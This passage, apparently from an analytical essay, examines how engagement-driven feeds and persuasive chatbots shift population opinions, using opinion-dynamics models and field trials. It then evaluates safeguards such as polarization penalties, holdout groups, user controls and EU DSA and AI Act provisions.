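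One study points to longer-lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments had not faded after two weeks. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers, so the trials with thousands of participants are a much better guide.

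All these participants agreed to a political conversation, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life, so the effects better indicate how much a chatbot can persuade an attentive listener than how much it persuades a population.

### From one user to the whole population

The trials on X and Facebook compared individuals while nearly everyone they knew kept their usual feed, so the results leave out any effects of changing their friends' feeds too. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, and the models in which people influence each other predict a lot of it.

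The following illustration is the author's own and comes from none of the papers. It adds a feed to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the long run, person $i$'s opinion is

$$x_i=s\,u_i+(1-s)\big[(1-w)\,\bar x_i+w\,r_i\big]$$

where $u_i$ is the innate opinion, $\bar x_i$ is the average opinion of the many people whom $i$ hears from, $r_i$ is the position of the feed, $s$ is stubbornness and $w$ is the weight of the feed. Let $s=0.2$ and $w=0.1$.

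If the feed of a single person moves by one unit, that person's opinion moves by $0.8\times0.1=0.08$. Their friends barely change, so nothing more happens. If everyone's feed moves by one unit, each person also hears from friends who have moved. The common shift $\Delta$ then satisfies

$$\Delta=0.08+0.72\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{0.08}{0.28}\approx0.29$$

The population moves more than three and a half times as far as the trial would suggest. A larger trial wouldn't reveal this. If half the population gets the new feed and everyone mixes evenly, the treated half moves by 0.18. The control half moves by 0.10 because it hears from treated people, so the difference is still 0.08.

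Randomizing whole communities would help. If 80% of the influence on a person comes from within their community, treating everyone in that community and few people outside it moves its members by about 0.19, two thirds of the full effect. But real communities overlap, and a platform has far fewer communities than users, so such trials give less precise estimates.

How much an individual trial understates the effect depends heavily on stubbornness. The table keeps the feed's weight at 0.1.

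| Stubbornness | Shift if one person is treated | Shift if everyone is treated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.66 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

With these ratios, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X would become 0.43 if everyone switched and stubbornness were 0.2, but only 0.15 if stubbornness were 0.8. Nobody has measured stubbornness or the weight of the feed for X's users, so neither figure is an estimate. A population-wide change would also alter what people write. If a new ranking rewards activists, more people may post like activists. A trial on a few thousand users can't produce that response.

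Other factors make a population effect smaller than a trial suggests. People listen to many sources that a platform doesn't control. If half of the social influence on each person comes from people whose opinions the platform never affects, the shift of 0.29 in the example falls to 0.125. Users may also counteract the change. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw less like-minded content engaged with a higher proportion of the like-minded content they still saw, and Nyhan and colleagues note that people might look for it elsewhere online. If rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out.

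If a feed's influence fades over time, its eventual effect on a whole population can be smaller than the effect a short trial on one person would find. Suppose people get used to a new feed and its influence drops to a quarter of its initial strength. If everyone gets the feed, the population settles 0.07 from where it started, whereas the short trial would have found a shift of 0.08. Measured effects also depend on who is sampled. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only active users and expect weaker effects on people who seldom open X.

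Social amplification could plausibly outweigh these opposing forces, or be outweighed by them, so the trials don't establish whether the population effect is larger or smaller than the individual one.

### Which predictions fit the data?

The X study supports the claim that a ranking can move a population's average opinion even if its designers aim only for engagement. It also supports the idea of a closed loop, although the loop it found runs through the accounts people choose to follow, which most of the models leave out. Rossi's feed would stop reflecting an old preference after enough new clicks, whereas a follow list keeps reflecting it until the user edits the list.

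Persuasion fades, which favors models with an anchor over those in which an opinion stays where a message leaves it until something else moves it. The elite in Kunievsky's model relies on opinions staying where it moves them. If most of a shift is gone within months, the elite would have to keep paying for persuasion, and it would make little sense to prepare today for a policy it might want in a few years. Jiang's prediction that interests drift without limit concerns endless repetition, which no trial has attempted.

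Models also make different predictions about people who start far from a message. Averaging models predict that these people move the most, while bounded confidence models predict that they don't move at all. In the model of Grünter and colleagues, a strong message can backfire. The results of the chatbot trials fit averaging best. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, while chatbots that supported a person's own candidate had little effect. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

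On X, the pattern looks more like bounded confidence. Switching the algorithm on raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Democrats saw the larger increase, but their views hardly changed, and the overall effect came from Republicans and Independents. The sample is too small to settle the point. Both results could be right, because people's willingness to listen to opposing views may depend as much on the medium as on the person. A user can scroll past an unwelcome post, whereas a paid participant has to stay in the conversation for at least two exchanges.

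The data fit poorly with models in which a feed settles almost entirely on one side, as in the example from Rossi's model where 95% of articles take the same position. On Facebook in 2020, the median user got about half of their content from like-minded sources and 15% from sources on the other side, and only one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so the feed may carry little weight in a person's political opinions. That would help to explain why cutting like-minded content had no measurable effect.

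Some models also assume that extreme content produces the most engagement. In an exploratory analysis of X, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds on other platforms, a feed that maximizes engagement would tend to show more political posts, but would not particularly favor hostile ones.

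Fitting arguments to the listener's profile mattered less in the chatbot trials than personalization does in the theory. Giving a chatbot information about the person, or training it on such information, added only 0.43 points to the effect. In the control models, however, personalization means responding to each person's current opinion. A chatbot does this with every reply, whether or not it has a profile, so the more relevant measure is the advantage of conversations over fixed messages. That advantage was roughly seven to eight times as large as the gain from personal information.

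The trials can't test several of the predictions. They report average effects, so they would miss individual shifts that cancel out, such as those in Lanzetti's model. A long-horizon recommender could take longer to shift preferences than the seven weeks for which researchers tested X's feed, and they couldn't see what the system was learning in that time. Kunievsky predicts an even split in a whole electorate over many changes of policy, and there is no control group for that.

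## Which safeguards do the models support?

Nobody knows how far feeds move whole populations, so a safeguard has to be judged both by its drawbacks and by how well it would work if the effects turned out to be large. The models help with the second judgment because they show which part of the closed loop a safeguard would change and what it would leave unchanged.

### Changing the objective

A designer can limit engagement's weight in the objective, penalize departures from safe shifts or train a myopic system. The first two remedies require knowledge of users' opinions or preferences, which platforms don't observe. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that needs only clicks once it is running. It minimizes

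$$\varphi=-\sum_i \Pr(\text{user } i \text{ clicks})+\gamma\sum_i s(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is user $i$'s opinion on a scale from −1 to 1 and $\gamma$ sets how much polarization counts against clicks. In their simulations, $s$ is zero for opinions between −0.5 and 0.5. Beyond those limits it is the squared distance to the nearer one, so a user at 0.8 adds 0.09. The penalty therefore measures extremity, not spread.

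The recommender shows each user content at a fixed position for 60 steps, which gives opinions time to settle, and then adjusts all the positions $p$ at once:

$$p\;\leftarrow\;p-\eta\Big(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial p}+H^{\top}\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x}\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of content on clicks, and the second is its effect through people's opinions. The entry $H_{ij}$ is how much user $i$'s settled opinion moves when user $j$'s content moves by one unit.

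The recommender has to estimate almost everything in this formula. One neural network infers opinions from click rates and content, and another learns how clicks depend on opinions and content. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, estimates $H$ by comparing changes in content with the changes in inferred opinions that follow. Early on, the recommender also varies its content slightly at random, because it can't learn anything about $H$ from content that never changes.

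The matrix $H$ matters because much of a recommendation's effect can fall on people who never see it. Suppose, with invented weights, that everyone in a large population gives a weight of 0.2 to the feed, 0.2 to their innate opinion and 0.6 to the population's average opinion. Changing one person's content by one unit then shifts that person's opinion by 0.2 and everyone else's by a combined 0.3, so a recommender that treats users separately would leave 60% of its effect out of its calculations.

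Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that their recommender stays, on average, near a point where no small change in content would improve the objective. The remaining gap depends on estimation errors and random variation, and doesn't vanish with time. The proof also assumes that any fixed set of recommendations leads to a single settled state. Bounded-confidence models violate this assumption because their final clusters depend on people's initial opinions.

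In a simulation with 15 users, a recommender that used social ties had a polarization cost about 9.3% lower than a version that ignored them, and got about 1.3% more clicks. Both versions penalized polarization, so these figures measure the benefit of knowing the network rather than that of the penalty. Raising $\gamma$ reduced polarization further without losing many clicks. But about half of the simulated users liked content close to their own opinion, and the researchers expect the recommender would lose more clicks if everyone preferred extreme content.

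The system also needs users' opinions as well as their clicks before it starts. To train the networks, the platform shows everyone random content for 100 steps, asks for their opinions, and repeats this 500 times. That takes 50,000 steps, twice the length of the simulated run. Size is another obstacle, because $H$ has 225 entries for 15 users but would have about $3\times10^{17}$ for 550 million. A real platform would therefore have to work with groups of users.

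*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) reduces the information that each recommendation needs. The unrestricted optimum may use everyone's opinions to choose one person's content, while the structured version uses only the opinions of people the designer selects, such as the user's own contacts. Finding the exact best structured rule is too hard, so Mariano and Frasca solve simpler problems that give good rules, and for large networks they check stability cluster by cluster. Both shortcuts can reduce performance. Unlike the click-based system, this one needs people's opinions as input.

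The method works only if the cost is strictly positive, which means that no choice of content can make an extreme opinion pay. The paper adds a penalty, with weight $w_C$, on mismatch between the content and the user's opinion. For one user and one topic, the requirement becomes

$$w_D+w_P>\frac{(w_E/2+w_C)^2}{w_X+w_C}-w_C$$

where $w_D$, $w_P$, $w_E$ and $w_X$ are the weights on drift, polarization, engagement and exposure. With $w_C=0$ this is the earlier condition on the engagement weight. If $w_E=6$ and $w_X=1$, the other two penalties must exceed 9 without a mismatch penalty, 7 with $w_C=1$, and never less than 5 however large $w_C$ becomes. Keeping content close to a user's present opinion therefore helps, because it stops the recommender from leading the user outward, but it can't replace the other penalties.

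### Is reducing polarization also steering?

The condition counts the drift and polarization penalties equally, but they lead users to different opinions. All three designs below satisfy the condition for a user with an innate opinion of 0.6 and an anchoring strength of 1, with $w_E=2$, $w_X=1$ and $w_C=0$.

| Polarization weight | Drift weight | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
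| 0 | 2 | 0.90 |

With only a polarization penalty, the recommender halves the numerical value of this person's opinion. With only a drift penalty of the same size, it still pushes the opinion outward to gain engagement. Combining the two penalties leaves the opinion unchanged, but a designer could find the right balance only by knowing how strongly people are anchored.

A platform that penalizes polarization is thus steering people toward an opinion distribution it has chosen, and it pushes the minority harder than the majority. Suppose 10% of people are at 1 and the rest are at 0, so the mean is 0.1. Moving a member of the minority slightly toward the mean reduces the variance nine times as much as moving a member of the majority the same distance. A penalty on distance from neutral also spares the majority if neutral is set at 0, and somebody has to decide where neutral is. Votes for women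 were once an extreme demand, and a recommender with such a penalty would have worked against the people making it.

Recommenders may also be least accurate for members of small groups. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop in which a system predicts under-represented users poorly, shows them less relevant content and gets less engagement from them, so it has less data to improve its predictions. A recommender that infers opinions from clicks would probably make its largest errors about the same people it steers most strongly.

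Chandrasekaran's group partly avoids the problem by not penalizing opinions between −0.5 and 0.5. A drift penalty relies less on a judgment about what people should think, but it requires an estimate of where their opinions would have settled without the recommender. Another option is to demote hostile posts regardless of their position on issues, as the reranking experiment on X did. That seems easier to defend, although someone still has to define hostility, and that definition can also be slanted.

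### Measuring the effect

A holdout group is a random set of users who don't receive the system under study. The X experiment suggests that a holdout should start on the day people join, since switching the algorithm off later had no detectable effect on attitudes. A platform easily has enough users for one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, finding a shift of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,100 people in each group. A shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300, and one of 0.02 takes about 39,000.

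The platform would also have to survey the same people repeatedly, record their initial opinions and report the largest individual shifts as well as the average. Otherwise it could miss individual changes that leave the overall distribution of opinions the same, or harm to a small susceptible group.

Even a large holdout can understate the effect, because its members hear from people who do get the feed. In the earlier Friedkin–Johnsen illustration, with stubbornness of 0.2, the measured shift would be 0.08 instead of 0.29 unless the platform held out whole communities. People without a ranked feed may also use the platform less or leave, which makes the remaining holdout less comparable to everyone else.

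Outside access to platform data matters because platforms have little reason to publish unwelcome results. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. Judging by the models, researchers need records of what each person saw, which version of the ranking system chose it and who the person followed at the time. Public posts and clicks aren't enough. De Pasquale and her co-authors point out that a missing click may only mean that the user never saw the item.

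In practice, researchers have had poor access to platform data. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary EU commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' data access. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### Variety and competing systems

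In Rossi's model, showing people more varied content reduces the shift in opinion, but the user's opinion climbs back if the site later cuts the variety again. Similarly, De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a one-time fairness correction can fail because the feedback loop restores the imbalance. They recommend building fairness into the objective over a longer period, and argue that this can also improve a platform's performance.

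The field evidence that variety helps is weak. Showing Facebook users less like-minded content for three months didn't measurably change their attitudes. Exploration also sometimes backfired in Jiang's simulations.

Using several recommenders does not ensure that their errors offset one another. They all learn from the same person, so they can reinforce each other even if the companies running them have no contact. Suppose a neutral user divides their time equally between two click-driven feeds like Rossi's, with the same weights as before. The first feed has settled on supportive articles and the second still chooses at random. The first alone moves the user's opinion to about 0.23, so the user now clicks on 61% of supportive articles and 39% of opposing ones. The second feed therefore learns to favor supportive articles too.

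Spreading users' posts evenly across five language models with biases of similar size would reduce the typical average bias by 55% if the biases were independent, but by only 8% if they had a correlation of 0.8. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, and suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason.

Competition could do more against deliberate steering. In the market model of Hardt and colleagues, two firms with interchangeable services can lose all their power over users, because users who dislike how one firm treats them can leave. This protection depends on users noticing how they are treated. In Kunievsky's model, competition between elites doesn't reliably protect the public, because cheap persuasion lets each elite overturn the other's majorities.

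Competing for attention may weaken other safeguards. Carroll and colleagues' preference-shift penalty reduced engagement by 30% in simulation, and a platform that accepts such a loss may lose users to one that doesn't. Competition therefore looks more promising against a slant that users can see than against the side effects of optimizing for engagement. A rule that binds all large platforms would remove the disadvantage of adopting such a safeguard first.

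### Giving users control

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. Such a version, such as a chronological feed of followed accounts, stops the ranking from adapting to the user. It doesn't undo changes the ranking has already caused, including the new follows that X's algorithm prompted.

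A better off switch would therefore also help users review their follows, for example by listing the accounts they found through recommendations. Nobody has tested whether this would reverse the effect on opinions. Deleting these follows automatically would be wrong, because people may have come to value them.

Turning off the feed only partly protects a person, because they still hear from people who use it. Suppose 24% of the population in the Friedkin–Johnsen illustration turned it off, the same share that used X's chronological feed before the experiment. Their opinions would still move by 0.16, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

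Independent reranking tools give users more than an on/off choice. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues tested worked without X's cooperation and measurably changed how warmly users felt toward political opponents. The trial was short, but it is better evidence than most safeguards have.

Such a tool can only reorder the posts the platform sends it, and a browser extension doesn't work inside a phone app. It is also a recommender, so if one reranker became dominant, its designers would hold much of the power the platform used to have. A language model that scores posts could add its own bias. Users would choose among tools according to their current preferences, which an earlier feed may have shaped.

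### European law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act treats opinion steering as a possible risk that platforms must assess, but doesn't prohibit it. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and to consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

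On November 6, 2026, the European Commission applied both articles to TikTok's recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission preliminarily found fault with TikTok's risk assessment and its remedies, and that the finding has implications for other platforms with similar feeds.

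The Commission had already challenged TikTok's infinite scrolling in February. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the company faces a fine of up to 6% of its parent's global turnover. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalized recommendation among the features at issue.

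These findings are all preliminary, and they concern addiction and mental health. They show that the Commission is willing to examine a closed loop, but political opinions would be a harder case. When a feed worsens an eating disorder, a regulator can point to an accepted account of harm. To call a shift in opinion harmful, the regulator would first have to choose a baseline, and letting a government judge which opinions are harmful is itself dangerous.

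Three provisions of the EU's AI Act seem to address steering more directly. Most of the act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the ban took effect in February 2025. A company can't escape it just by denying that it meant to distort behavior. But a feed that slightly influences millions of people, using posts they can all see, would probably not meet the ban's other conditions.

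Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behavior as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These rules apply from December 2, 2027. They would cover a system built for the elite in Kunievsky's model, but not an engagement-driven feed that had the same effect unintentionally.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026) exclude recommenders and text auto-completion from this duty. In a communication of July 20, the European Commission (2026) approved the draft guidelines, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. According to the guidelines, national authorities and the EU's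 AI Office share enforcement.

### Does slanted editing escape these rules?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a platform can legally let its language model slant users' posts. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but doesn't clearly require them to test for slant. Providers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that biased editing would count as one. The act's election rules wouldn't apply without intent to influence the vote. Its duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. The Digital Services Act may not prevent the practice either, because a slanted edit need not be illegal or false, and nobody has yet shown that such edits damage civic discourse.

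The argument is persuasive about how the rules are enforced today, but less so about what they could cover. The AI Act's explanation of systemic risk, which Tsirtsis and colleagues quote, mentions harmful bias that poses risks to "communities or societies". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. An accidental slant may not count as strategic, but keeping it after an audit has revealed it would be harder to excuse.

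Another possible safeguard is the marking rule in Article 50(2), which requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes an exemption for standard editing that doesn't change substance or meaning. An edit that makes a hesitant post enthusiastic arguably does change its meaning, so the exemption shouldn't apply. For certain systems already on the market, the rule has applied only since December 2, 2026. The mark also shows only that AI produced the text, not which way the AI slanted it, and ordinary readers can't see it.

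The TikTok case also weakens the DSA part of the argument. The Commission objected to the repeated exposure the feed creates, and didn't need to show that any single video was illegal or false. Slanted edits could likewise be assessed by their accumulated effect. That still requires evidence of harm, and the platforms hold most of the data that could provide it.

Some rules outside the EU address recommenders directly. China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation require platforms to let users turn off personalized recommendations and forbid using algorithms to manipulate rankings in order to influence public opinion. The state also requires platforms to promote mainstream values, which is itself a form of steering. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized feeds for minors.

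The table sets each safeguard against the assumption it depends on most.

| Safeguard | Assumption it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on extreme opinions | Opinions settle predictably, and the platform can infer them | Proof and a 15-user simulation by Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Penalty on drift | Someone can estimate opinions without the system | Stability theory from Mariano and Frasca; no field test |
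| Myopic training | No outside selection rewards long-run influence | Failed in some tests by Krueger and colleagues |
| Holdout from sign-up | Little influence passes between the groups | Indirect: on X, switching on and switching off had different effects |
| Researchers' data access | Records show what each user saw | A legal duty with poor compliance |
| More varied content | People are anchored, and the variety is permanent | Works in Rossi's model; no attitude change on Facebook |
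| Several independent systems | Their biases differ | Hardt's market model; Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases |
| Feed without profiling | Effects end when the ranking stops | No detectable reversal on X |
| Independent reranking | Users can choose a tool they would endorse | About two points of warmth in a ten-day trial |
| Labels on AI text | Readers can correct for a slant they can't see | Untested for slant; warning writers had no reliable effect |
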